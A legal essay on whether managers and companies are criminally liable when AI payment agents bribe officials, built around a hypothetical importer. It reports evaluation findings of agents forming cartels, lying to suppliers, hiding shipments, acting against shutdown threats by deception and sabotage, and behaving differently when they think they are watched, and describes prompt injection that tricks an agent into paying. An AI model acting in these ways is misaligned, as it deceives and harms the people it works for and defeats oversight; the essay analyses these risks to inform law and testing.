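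In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had described an attempt by Claude Fable 5 to control a competitor. The model planned to turn him into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also called price-fixing unethical and illegal, but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten.

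Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, rather than what does the most harm. That would be worrying for the importer, because a corrupt $900 consultancy fee is hard to tell from an honest one. However, Andon Labs warns against reading much into one evaluation.

The results also change quickly from one version to the next:

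| Model and month of report | Price-fixing | Lying to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Yes, but less than earlier Claude models | None found |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Started every cartel in five arena games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Rejected it about thirty times and never took part | Yes |

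The September results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers six solo runs of each model and four arena games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied, but its GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

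Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, for example, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. This standard is stricter than the one many evaluations use, so a prosecutor would find the results easier to defend in court.

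Opus 4.8 had a different weakness, which was falling for scams. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as its predecessor did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". An agent like that might pay the officer's brother because he had tricked it, without intending to influence customs. A manager who had read only this result would have known that the agent could waste the company's money, but not that it could bribe.

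### Simulated governments and offices

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) studied corruption by officials. They had AI agents play government institutions, such as the treasury, the central bank and parliament. Each simulation had 21 to 28 agents and followed one of three templates, called communist, socialist and federal. The templates differ in how they arrange power and oversight, and they warn against reading the labels as claims about real countries. Another AI model then judged the transcripts for corruption.

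The paper reports tests of six models, each run 8 to 12 times with each template. Its measure of "core corruption" includes bribery, theft, extortion, fraud and favouritism. GPT-5 mini met this measure in 6 of 8 runs with the communist template, 5 of 12 with the federal template and 3 of 10 with the socialist template. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met it in 6 of 10 federal runs and none of the 10 socialist runs. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, met it in every run.

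These figures are weak evidence of how often an agent pays a bribe. Bribery and kickbacks are one of the judge's 14 categories, and Vedanta and Kumaraguru give no separate count for it. One of their examples of bribery is a sentence about black-market fuel syndicates bribing transport officers, which is an event in the story rather than a bribe offered by an agent. A whole run counts as corrupt if the judge flags a single passage. When human annotators checked a sample of 200 passages, they agreed with 82% of the judge's flags, and the judge had caught 74% of the passages they considered corrupt.

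Another difference is that the agents played officials who might take a bribe, whereas the importer's agent is a private party that might pay one.

*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested office agents in industries such as insurance, law and sales. In each scenario, an agent doing routine work discovers a threat to itself, such as a plan to shut it down, and an improper way to respond. Ten models each responded 25 times to each of 35 scenarios. The share of responses in which the agent chose the improper action ranged from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

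The misconduct here is mostly deception, sabotage and pressure on colleagues. In the scenario closest to bribery, the agent would be the recipient of any bribe. A supplier offers it a trial of a more capable version of the agent, and it can accept without asking its managers.

The published results from these three projects would support a claim that some agents break rules to reach a goal. None of them reports how often an agent with a budget pays an official. To show that the importer's manager knew of that risk, a prosecutor would need evidence closer to the facts of the case.

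### From a test to the importer's agent

Suppose the importer ran its own trial of the agent in February, using 50 simulated customs disputes. In four of them, the agent offered the officer a payment or work for a relative. The manager launched the agent in March, and the agent paid the consultancy in September.

The prosecutor should first check whether the agent that paid was the version that had been tested. If the developer released a new model in May and the importer's system switched to it automatically, the February report describes software that the importer no longer used by September. A manager who read bad results for an old version may honestly believe that the new one is better, and he may be right. Opus 5 joined cartels in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 joined none in four. But an automatic update also weakens a defence based on clean test results, because the manager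 allowed untested software to take over the payments.

The instructions and the setting matter too. The Vending-Bench models were told to make more money than their competitors, and such pressure can make agents behave worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from no corrupt runs in ten to six in ten when only the simulated government changed. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the threat and the opportunity from the office tests, every model's rate fell to 1.3% or less. The four offers in the February trial are a serious warning if the trial used the real objective and a realistic officer, but they mean much less if the testers told the agent that bribes were normal in this port and that it would lose its job without the lower heading.

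A defence lawyer's argument that the agent knew it was in a simulation concerns the agent, and hardly matters if the manager took the four offers seriously when he read them, even if an expert later supports it. The argument does have some evidence behind it. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", and Andon Labs thinks a model can rationalise misconduct that it believes will affect no real people. But a model that expects someone to be watching may also behave better in a test than at work. Opus 4.8 wondered, "is this 'collusion' something I'd get reported for?" The tests could therefore either overstate or understate the agent's misconduct at work.

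What the manager read may be the hardest thing to prove. Suppose the analyst's 80-page report describes the four offers on page 61, but the summary on page 1 mentions only "four policy deviations in customs scenarios". A manager who read only the summary did not learn that the agent offers bribes. A record that he opened the file is therefore weak evidence that he knew of the offers, while a reply asking "what did it offer them?" is strong evidence.

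News reports about other companies' agents are even weaker evidence. If he had forwarded the TechRepublic article to a colleague before the launch, the prosecutor could show that he knew a profit-seeking agent might lie to suppliers and fix prices. The article also recommends human review of negotiations with outsiders. But it does not mention bribery, so it would support only an inference that he had thought about law-breaking in general. It also gets some facts wrong, such as presenting $11,182, Opus 5's score in the solo test, as the model's record in the competition.

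His response to the result also matters. If he added a payee check, ran the 50 disputes again and saw no offers, the February report becomes part of his defence. Adding a sentence that forbids bribery is a weaker response, but not an absurd one. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested. Vedanta and Kumaraguru, though, conclude that light safeguards do not reliably prevent severe failures. They describe a charter that begins "No bribes", but say they have not yet compared private-channel runs with and without it. A manager who relied on such a sentence without a second trial took some risk, though perhaps not a grossly unreasonable one.

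If he changed nothing, the report is strong evidence of recklessness. It does not by itself show a corrupt purpose, because he may have seen the offers as a defect and hoped they would not recur. The savings in the trial could be better evidence of purpose. Suppose the agent obtained the lower heading only in the four disputes where it made an offer, and the manager then promised his directors the lower heading because of the trial. He would have been relying on a saving that he had seen the agent obtain only by bribery.

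### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the importer ran 300 simulated disputes and saw no bribes. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no bribes in 300 independent runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The manager would have reasonable grounds to think that the rate is below about 1%, but no grounds to think it is much lower.

The number of bribes that a 1% rate would produce depends on how often the agent has an opportunity to pay one. If each of the agent's 5,000 annual payments gave it the same chance to bribe someone as a test dispute, the importer could expect 50 bribes a year. If only 200 of those payments coincided with a pending customs decision, it could expect two. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the importer would need about 3,000 clean runs.

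Published tests are usually far smaller than that. Vedanta and Kumaraguru calculate that their best result, zero in ten runs, is compatible with a true rate of up to 30.8%. Bad results from small tests are imprecise too. Four offers in 50 disputes is a rate of 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

More runs do not help if they are all alike. If the testers wrote one scenario, with an officer who never hints at a bribe, and repeated it 300 times, they learned only how the agent treats honest officers. It might behave differently when an officer hints at a bribe by mentioning his brother's consultancy. The agent might also start paying bribes only after months of dealing with the same people, which a test lasting an afternoon would miss.

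For the criminal law, though, a clean test is much better evidence of what the manager believed than of how the agent behaves. He is reckless only if he was aware of a substantial risk, and someone who has seen 300 disputes without a bribe will usually believe that the risk is small, even if he is bad at statistics. The test loses this value if he arranged for it to be clean, for example by telling the analyst to leave out the disputes in which officers ask for money, and that instruction would be worse for him than having no test.

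### Reasons not to test

A company that never tests its agent has no bad results for prosecutors to find. If test reports appear in indictments, lawyers may advise their clients to run fewer tests, and companies will know less about the agents they let spend money. Vedanta and Kumaraguru recommend stress tests before agents receive real authority over public functions. A rule that treats every bad result as evidence of guilt would discourage those tests.

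This danger is fairly small for a company that acts on what it finds. The February report hurts the manager only if he read it and launched the agent without dealing with the problem. A company that would have launched despite bad results gains the most from not testing, and the law has little reason to protect it.

Even honest companies have reason to fear test records, because real results are hard to interpret. Suppose an analyst marks 60 transcripts from 3,000 runs as odd, and the company fixes the 20 that look worst. After the September payment, a prosecutor finds that in transcript 37 the agent had offered to "support the officer's family business". The payment now seems foreseeable, although in February that offer was one line among thousands. A company might reasonably prefer not to create 60 documents that will later be read with hindsight.

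The company could try to keep the test reports confidential by running the tests through its lawyers. In the United States this would help only partly. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege for a company's communications with its lawyers does not cover the underlying facts. An engineer who watched the agent offer money could still have to testify about it. If the manager wanted to rely on a test that showed no bribery in his defence, the company would probably have to give up the privilege and disclose the other test reports.

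Refusing to test can sometimes be wilful blindness, which many courts treat as knowledge. Suppose the importer planned 300 runs, the agent offered a bribe in three of the first ten, and the manager cancelled the rest and told the analyst not to write anything down. The manager suspected the truth and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

Most refusals to test are not like that. If a consultant offers to run a bribery test for $20,000 and the manager declines because he thinks the agent only handles freight bills, he is not wilfully blind, because he doesn't believe a bribe is likely. The less a company tests, the less reason its managers have to believe bribery is likely, so the doctrine is weakest against a company that has avoided testing from the start. Even where the doctrine applies, it proves only knowledge, not purpose. It is therefore unlikely to make many companies test.

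Rewards would probably be a stronger incentive. Testing an agent well and fixing the problems found would help a company prove the "adequate procedures" defence in the UK, though that is a weak incentive if the offence of failing to prevent bribery does not cover an AI agent's payments. American prosecutors also consider compliance programmes when deciding whether to charge a company.

A legislature could adapt a rule from accident law. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the owner was at fault, partly so that owners are not afraid to make repairs. A similar rule could stop prosecutors from using a test result against a company that fixed the problem and tested again before launch, while still letting them use it against a company that read the result and did nothing.

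### Three employees and one bribe

So far, the same manager has read the report and approved the launch. In a larger company, different people may do these two things. Suppose an analyst reads the February results and files them, as her job requires. A finance manager, who has never seen them, sets up the agent's payment powers and leaves out the payee check. The operations director approves the launch based on a one-page form with a ticked box next to "testing complete". In September the agent pays the $900.

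None of the three is guilty of bribery. The analyst knew that the agent might offer bribes but had no say in the launch. The finance manager and the director, who could have prevented the payment, did not know of this risk. They may have been negligent, but bribery requires more than negligence. Together, however, the three knew everything that a reckless manager would have known.

Respondeat superior, the American rule that attributes employees' crimes to their company, can apply even to a junior employee's crime. If the analyst had wanted the bribes paid and had hidden the results so that the launch would go ahead, her guilt could be attributed to the importer. But here no employee committed the offence.

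Prosecutors might then turn to collective knowledge. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000. The law required banks to report cash withdrawals above that amount, and the bank had not reported these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew in the course of their work, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction because companies divide work and knowledge among their employees, and should not be able to escape liability by doing so.

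Between them, the importer's employees knew that the agent sometimes offered bribes, that it could pay anyone and that it was about to start work. A court might therefore find that the company was aware of the risk, and perhaps that it was reckless.

But awareness of a risk is not a corrupt purpose, and if none of the three people had a corrupt purpose, combining what they knew does not create one. Even in the bank's case, the government had to prove that the failure to report was wilful, and the court relied partly on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty, not just on the combined knowledge of its employees. Such indifference may be enough when a bank fails to file a required form, but it is not enough for bribery, which requires a corrupt purpose.

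Other courts have been wary of the doctrine even for knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, another federal appeals court refused to let a jury combine what innocent employees knew to find that the company had acted knowingly. The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in a 1997 article that *Bank of New England* is better understood as a case of wilful blindness. If they are right, the decision would not help a case against an importer whose employees simply failed to talk to one another.

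The doctrine also adds up only what employees know. The agent's logs may record that the consultancy belongs to the officer's brother, but that fact doesn't count if nobody at the importer read them. The same goes for a warning that the agent sends to an unread mailbox, like the one that sent automatic replies to the Vending-Bench models. To count such facts, a court would have to extend the doctrine to whatever is in a company's files. Since companies now store far more than anybody could read, that would make them responsible for knowing almost everything they store.

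English law reaches the same result through the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The Act makes an organisation guilty if a senior manager commits a listed economic crime while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The list includes the offences in sections 1 and 6 of the Bribery Act. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing, or deciding how to manage, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The operations director of an importer almost certainly qualifies, but the analyst does not.

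This rule, in force since December 2023, reaches further down a company than the old identification principle, which usually stopped near the board, but it still requires a single senior manager to have committed the offence. The analyst's knowledge does not count as the director's, so the importer is not guilty under it. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, set out to extend the rule from economic crimes to all offences. That makes little difference to bribery, which the rule already covered. It would matter more if Parliament created a separate offence of recklessly deploying an AI agent, because the rule could then apply to that offence without any change to the list of economic crimes.

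English judges have previously refused to combine different people's faults. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people, an inquiry found failings at every level of the company. In related proceedings, a court said that evidence against one person could not strengthen the case against another, and the later prosecution of the company for manslaughter collapsed. Parliament then passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under that Act, the jury considers how the organisation managed its activities, and the prosecutor does not have to identify a guilty manager.

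A similar offence for payment agents would suit the split case. The prosecutor would have to prove that the importer's process for approving agents fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect, for example because test reports never reached the person who signed the form. But this would be an offence of bad management, and calling the importer a briber for it would be misleading.

Before giving up on the existing offences, investigators should ask who designed the form. If the director once received full test reports and then told the analyst to send only a tick, he may have deliberately avoided learning the results. His suspicions and that instruction could show that he was wilfully blind, so prosecutors would not need to combine three people's knowledge. Investigators should also ask whether the finance manager knew that the agent had no real payment controls. If he did, and the importer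 is a public company, he may have committed the FCPA offence of knowingly failing to implement a system of accounting controls, which does not depend on whether anyone showed him the February results.

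## Payments that nobody could have foreseen

An importer can test its agent well, check its payees, show every result to the manager who approves the launch, and still find that the agent has paid a bribe. The manager will say that nobody could have foreseen it. A prosecutor may reply that everyone knows AI agents do surprising things. Both could be right, because they describe the same payment at different levels of detail.

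### What the deployer has to foresee

Suppose 1,000 importers each run an agent that makes 5,000 payments a year, and one payment in 100,000 is a bribe. The agents would pay about 50 bribes a year in total, so at least one agent will almost certainly pay a bribe, although any one agent has only about a 5% chance of doing so and any one payment is almost certainly honest. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects lawyers in American negligence cases about AI agents to argue over how broadly to describe the risk, with the injured person describing it in general terms and the defendant describing the exact chain of events.

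Negligence law often requires only that the harm was foreseeable in general terms. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, although its makers designed it to avoid harming people and it harmed nobody in an enormous number of tests. Nobody can find out why. A court could still hold that the injury was foreseeable, because harm to an infant is a known risk of letting a robot move around a home, and the exact mechanism does not matter. The Commission suggests that this reasoning may be a problem for AI, where "unexpected outcomes are expected", because every harm might then count as foreseeable.

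However, a negligence claim can fail even if the harm was foreseeable. The robot's makers would not be liable if they had taken all reasonable precautions. Abungu adds that American claims can also fail because the injury was of an unforeseeable type or resulted from an unexpected chain of events.

Criminal law also considers the kind of harm. Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant who intended or risked one result can be responsible for another if it involves the same kind of harm and is not "too remote or accidental". A manager who wanted customs officers bribed therefore has no defence just because the agent paid an officer the manager had never heard of.

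But the manager must have intended or risked that kind of harm. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person would have expected, while purpose and knowledge depend on what the manager himself wanted or believed. If he expected only that the agent would do something surprising, he did not want a bribe and was not practically certain of one.

Recklessness is harder, because a vague sense of danger is a kind of awareness. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, suggest broadening recklessness to cover people who know that their conduct is risky but do not realise the specific danger. They discuss the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists set up in 2014 to buy one random item a week from a dark web market, with a budget of $100 in bitcoin. Its purchases included fake designer jeans, a set of fire-brigade master keys and ten ecstasy pills. Swiss prosecutors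 seized the program and the pills but dropped the case three months later, citing the public interest in the questions the artwork raised. Under Lagioia and Sartor's proposal, a user who knew that such a program might make unlawful purchases would be criminally liable for the ecstasy, even if he had never thought of drugs.

That seems fair for a program running on a black market, where drugs are an obvious purchase. It would be harsher on the importer, whose agent deals mostly with honest freight companies. If the category is "unlawful transactions", a manager who had read that AI agents fix prices would be reckless about bribery. A narrower category, such as payments meant to influence officials, would still cover managers who did not foresee the details, but not those who were worried about something else.

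### Intervening causes

A defendant can also argue that someone else's act broke the chain of causation between his conduct and the harm. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the dead man, an informed adult, had freely chosen to inject himself.

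The Law Commission notes that a defendant might argue that an AI system's unpredicted output was an intervening cause. This would be a weak argument for the importer's manager, who switched the agent on so that it would make choices for him. An AI agent is also not an informed adult whose free choice could break the chain of causation. Gervais and Nay write that courts in contract cases are reluctant to let AI systems break the chain, and treat them as instruments of the companies that use them. Criminal courts would probably do the same.

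An unbroken causal chain can help a prosecutor attribute the agent's payment to the manager, but it does not show that he had a corrupt purpose. In each of the five cases below, the manager launched the agent in March to save money and did not want anyone bribed. The agent made a suspicious payment in September.

### A hidden owner

The officer's brother has registered the consultancy in the name of a friend with no connection to customs. A clerk looks up the owner, finds the friend's name and approves the payee. The agent then pays the consultancy $900 for tariff advice.

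If the agent also believed that the consultancy was independent, neither the importer's staff nor the agent was trying to influence the officer, so the payment was not a bribe on the importer's side. But if the officer had written to the agent that importers who used this firm tended to get good rulings, the agent's plan would look like bribery. The manager could have discovered this by reading the messages, though not by checking who owned the firm.

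The brother's deception is a deliberate human act, but it matters mainly because it explains why the manager did not know. A bribery charge against the manager would therefore fail. The officer is in a worse position, since an official can be guilty of taking a bribe even if the payer is innocent. The UK Bribery Act covers officials who take bribes, and since 2023 American law has covered foreign officials who demand or accept them from American companies.

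### Manipulation by the officer's agent

Now suppose the officer uses an AI agent to handle correspondence, and it sends the importer's agent a form with hidden instructions to pay a $900 "classification fee" to the consultancy. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, is well known among people who build agents. A manager whose agent reads strangers' messages and can also send money should expect someone to try it, though he would naturally think of theft before bribery.

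If the importer's agent mistook the fee for an official charge, the importer was defrauded. If the message openly offered the lower heading for $900 and the agent accepted, the payment has the form of a bribe, even though the officer's side asked first. Under the Justice Department's guide to the FCPA, extortion excuses a payment when the payer faces an imminent threat of physical harm, but not when he faces only economic pressure.

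If the officer wrote the hidden text or told his agent to collect the money, his conduct is the best candidate for an intervening cause in any of the five cases. He made a free and informed choice, and he is the person to prosecute. His choice should protect the manager less if the manager knew that officers at this port were tricking payment agents and left his own agent exposed, because that was the risk the manager took. Even then, the manager could be convicted only of an offence for which recklessness is enough.

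The officer's agent might also have acted on its own initiative, in which case two pieces of software would have agreed on a bribe. The Law Commission mentions a similar possibility, in which two competitors' agents agree on prices without either company knowing. No human act would break the chain of causation, but the officer would have as little guilty intent as the manager, so prosecutors would have no one to charge with bribery on either side.

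### A changed model

In the third case, the importer finds no problems when it tests the agent in February. In May the developer replaces the model, and the new version pays the officer's brother. The manager knew from the contract that updates would be automatic, so he could have known that the agent's behaviour might change, but not that it would change in this way. The developer may have known more, particularly if the model had made offers to officials in the developer's own tests before the release.

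The developer's engineers released the update deliberately, but they did not choose the bribe, and the manager had agreed to updates, so a court would probably not treat the release as breaking the chain of causation. But if the manager honestly relied on the February tests, he has a defence to any charge requiring more than negligence.

Abungu would be less forgiving of the developer. He argues that unpredictability results from developers' choices. They could build simpler systems whose workings people can follow, such as decision trees, but they prefer complex models because those perform better. He therefore thinks they should not escape liability by pleading that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. His proposal covers only negligence claims over personal injury, and he would still require a detailed inquiry into whether the developer was careless and how closely that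 carelessness was connected to the harm.

A prosecutor could try to extend the argument to the importer, which chose a self-updating agent instead of a program that pays only invoices matching an order. That choice is a good reason for the importer to bear the financial losses, but not for convicting the manager, who knew only that the agent might surprise him.

### A second agent

In the fourth case, the importer's agent hires another agent, run by an online customs service, to help with a tariff ruling. The second agent pays the consultancy and bills the importer $900 for "filing support". A check on the payee would have shown only the customs service, a well-known firm.

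Abungu warns that each additional agent brings its own risk of misbehaviour and makes oversight harder. If an importer's agent hires 20 others in a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bribing someone, the chance of at least one bribe is about 2%. The manager could have known that his agent could hire others, since he approved that power, and he could have required it to find out whom they paid. But his approval does not show that he suspected the hired agents would be corrupt.

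Neither agent is a free human actor, so the second agent's payment does not break the chain of causation. If a human broker at the customs service decided to pay the bribe, his decision probably would break it, at least in judging the manager's own guilt. But the importer itself might then be in more trouble than if software had paid, because in the UK the broker's crime could make it guilty of failing to prevent bribery.

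### An inducement no test had covered

The last agent passed tests involving cash, gifts, travel and jobs for relatives. In September it spends $900 on online adverts for the band the officer's daughter sings in, and writes to tell him. American law covers "anything of value", and the UK Act covers any "financial or other advantage", so the unusual form of the benefit makes little difference.

Nobody intervenes between the launch and the adverts. The manager could not have predicted the band, but he could have known that an agent has many ways to please an official. His defence depends on what he learned from the tests. If they showed no attempts to influence officers, he had no particular reason to expect any. But if the agent had offered cash in four disputes and he had responded only by blocking cash, he knew of the tendency and had prevented only one form of it. The adverts were the same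 kind of harm he had already seen, and he could be convicted of an offence of recklessness if the legislature had created one.

Lagioia and Sartor also consider a program that goes beyond its owner's criminal plan. The importer's agent would do this if the manager wanted it to bribe a customs officer and it also bribed a tax inspector. They would apply a rule that makes accomplices responsible for further crimes that are the natural and probable consequence of the planned one. They attribute the rule to English law among others, but in *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing an accomplice's further crime is only evidence of intending it. An English jury would need to find that the manager intended the second bribe, even if only on the condition that the first was not enough.

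### Continuing after a warning

In October, an auditor tells the manager that the consultancy belongs to the officer's brother and that customs reclassified the goods a week after the $900 arrived. The manager does nothing. He could say that he made his decision in March and has only failed to reverse it, and criminal law seldom punishes a failure to act.

Two English cases provide an answer to his argument. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The court upheld his conviction for assault, treating the pressure of the wheel as a continuing act that became criminal once he intended it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress on fire, and moved to another room, where he went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for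 arson because a person who discovers that he has created a danger must take reasonable steps to deal with it.

The manager's position is close to both. The agent is still spending the importer's money under his approval, and he can switch it off. Leaving it on after what he learned from the auditor is a new decision. If he lets it keep paying the consultancy, he probably knows where the money is going. If he also writes to his directors that the arrangement with customs is working well, a jury could infer that he wants the bribes to continue.

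Lagioia and Sartor compare AI systems with dangerous dogs, whose owners must muzzle them once they have caused injuries. They suggest that knowingly persisting with an unsafe system could be a wrong even if no further harm follows. Just as the owner may keep a muzzled dog, the importer may keep its agent, but it has to deal with the danger it has discovered. What this requires differs from case to case.

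| September's surprise | What the manager learns from it | A reckless way to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden owner | An ownership search can miss an official's relative | Paying new consultants during customs disputes without reading the agent's messages |
| Manipulation | The agent follows instructions hidden in documents | Letting it read strangers' documents with the same power to pay |
| Changed model | Clean tests of an old version prove little about a new one | Accepting the next update without testing it |
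| Second agent | A reputable payee can pass money on | Letting the agent hire others without finding out whom they pay |
| Untested inducement | The agent looks for ways to influence officers | Blocking adverts and nothing else |

The manager must have a reasonable time to respond. About 200 more payments would go through during a two-week investigation, but stopping all payments might strand goods at the port. He could, however, suspend payments to consultants within minutes while still letting freight bills through, and he would need a good explanation if he took two weeks to do that.

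The warning also has no effect on the September payment. Being pleased about that payment in October does not give the manager an intention he lacked when the agent made it. He can still commit a new crime by how he handles the payment, such as knowingly disguising the $900 in a public company's accounts.

### Hard AI crime

For some payments, no person will have been at fault at any stage. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, use that term for a crime-like act with four features. The AI agent chose the act itself, no human took part in the choice, the people behind the agent neither intended the act nor could reasonably have foreseen it, and the agent acted for the purpose that makes such conduct criminal. Their main example is a trading agent that learns to manipulate a market because manipulation is profitable. They contrast this with the case of Navinder Sarao, whose trading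 program contributed to the 2010 US "flash crash". Investigators could trace his intentions through the program.

Nerantzi and Sartor (2025), in *Crimes without criminals*, divide harms from AI into easy, medium and hard cases, and find a gap in culpability only in the hard ones. A manager who wanted bribes is an easy case. The consultancy with a hidden owner is not a hard AI crime if the agent was deceived too, because the agent had no corrupt aim. The clearest hard cases among the five are the changed model and the adverts, if the manager's tests showed no problems and nobody had warned him.

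Nerantzi and Sartor do not regard such cases as a failure of criminal law. They write that a harmful event for which nobody is culpable "might be a tragedy", but it is not a crime. They accept that misbehaviour is always possible in the abstract, but they think convicting people on that basis would amount to liability without fault.

Hindsight makes this danger worse. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants decided whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Others judged the same decision after learning that a flood had happened, and most found the city negligent for not taking the precautions. Jurors in the importer's case would already know about the bribe when they considered whether the manager had been aware of the risk. If they inferred the manager's awareness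 from the payment itself, an offence of recklessness would in practice become one of strict liability.

Ayres and Balkin have the opposite worry, that companies will use software to escape duties they would owe if people did the work. They argue that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. They propose that courts presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where an offence or civil wrong requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness in a human, they would hold the people who design and use the program to a standard of reasonableness.

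They justify this by arguing that the law examines people's actual thoughts partly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness of how others would take his words, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. This reason does not apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be afraid.

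This is persuasive when the consequence is damages, as in defamation and copyright, the two applications Ayres and Balkin work through. It is much less persuasive for the importer's manager, because he, not the software, would go to prison for bribery, and a subjective test protects that kind of liberty. A project on AI crime at the Max Planck Institute stays closer to personal fault. It treats human principals as the only suitable candidates for punishment, if they fail to build a legal compliance mechanism into their agents or delegate to them carelessly.

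If the importer had employed a human purchasing clerk who secretly bribed an officer, the clerk would be guilty and the American company might be guilty through him, but an honest manager would not be. Replacing the clerk with software does not change the manager's liability. The company gains, however, because it keeps the benefit of the bribe and no longer employs anyone whose guilt prosecutors can attribute to it. The complaint about immunity is therefore strong when applied to companies but weak when applied to individual managers who had no warning.

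### Remedies aimed at the company

The most direct remedy would extend the offence of failing to prevent crime to cover software. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes making it an offence to develop and deploy an AI system whose conduct causes harm above a set threshold, unless the company proves that it took reasonable precautions. Slabe describes this as negligence with the burden of proof reversed. He prefers it to the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat the AI system as an employee, because employers are liable for their employees' conduct however good their safeguards are.

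Slabe was writing about the hacking incidents of 2026, and his offence would need changes to cover bribery. The importer would fall outside the second element because it deployed its agent but did not develop the model. The first element fits even less well, because a $900 transfer is harmful only if it was a bribe, whereas a hacked server is damaged whatever the hacker wanted. Slabe counts it as an advantage that prosecutors would not have to match an AI system's conduct to the elements of an existing crime, but a version for bribery would still have to define the agent's purpose. The loss to the public might also be too small to reach any threshold.

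Other proposals focus on the people around the agent. According to Huq, the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch would have companies name a Responsible Person for an AI system, who would have legal duties and face criminal liability for breaching them negligently or recklessly. That would help where one employee reads the tests and another approves the launch. But the Responsible Person could become a scapegoat unless they have the power to stop the agent.

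Nerantzi and Sartor would try to deter the agent itself. In their example, a trading agent values honest trading at 2, undetected manipulation at 10, and detected manipulation at 8. With a one-in-five chance of detection, manipulation is worth 9.6 on average, so the agent chooses it. A penalty of 100 on detection lowers that average to −10.4, and the agent trades honestly. Any penalty above 38 would be enough.

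The method assumes that the agent calculates in this way and takes the penalty into account, but an agent built on a language model may not reliably do either. Sakib and colleagues warned the models in their simulated meme market that unethical choices might lead to removal, and the models still made many of them. Huq adds that an agent deterred from one unlawful strategy may find another. If the importer's agent learned that payments to consultants were penalised, it might turn to adverts for the officer's daughter.

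Fines on the company do not depend on how the agent reasons. Lagioia and Sartor recommend considering fines larger than any compensation, because many crimes go undetected and some leave no individual victim to sue. Suppose the lower tariff heading saves the importer $60,000, and the authorities detect one such bribe in five. A fine equal to the saving would cost $12,000 per bribe on average, so a company that tolerated bribery would still expect to profit. The fine would have to exceed about $295,000 to remove that expected profit, after subtracting the $900 payment.

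A civil penalty of this kind could apply without proof of intent, provided that the company could defend itself by showing it had taken reasonable precautions. Ayres and Balkin cite as a model a Senate bill of December 2023, which did not become law, that would have made people strictly liable for certain securities violations involving AI unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Under a similar rule for bribery, the importer that checked the consultancy's ownership would have a good defence, while one that accepted a new model without testing it might not. Judges would still have to guard against hindsight, but their mistakes would cost a company money rather than send a manager to prison.

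Under such a rule, an importer that had taken every reasonable precaution would pay no penalty, but it should still repay the duty that the bribe saved. Repayment requires no finding of guilt, and the importer would otherwise keep the profit from a bribe it says it never wanted.
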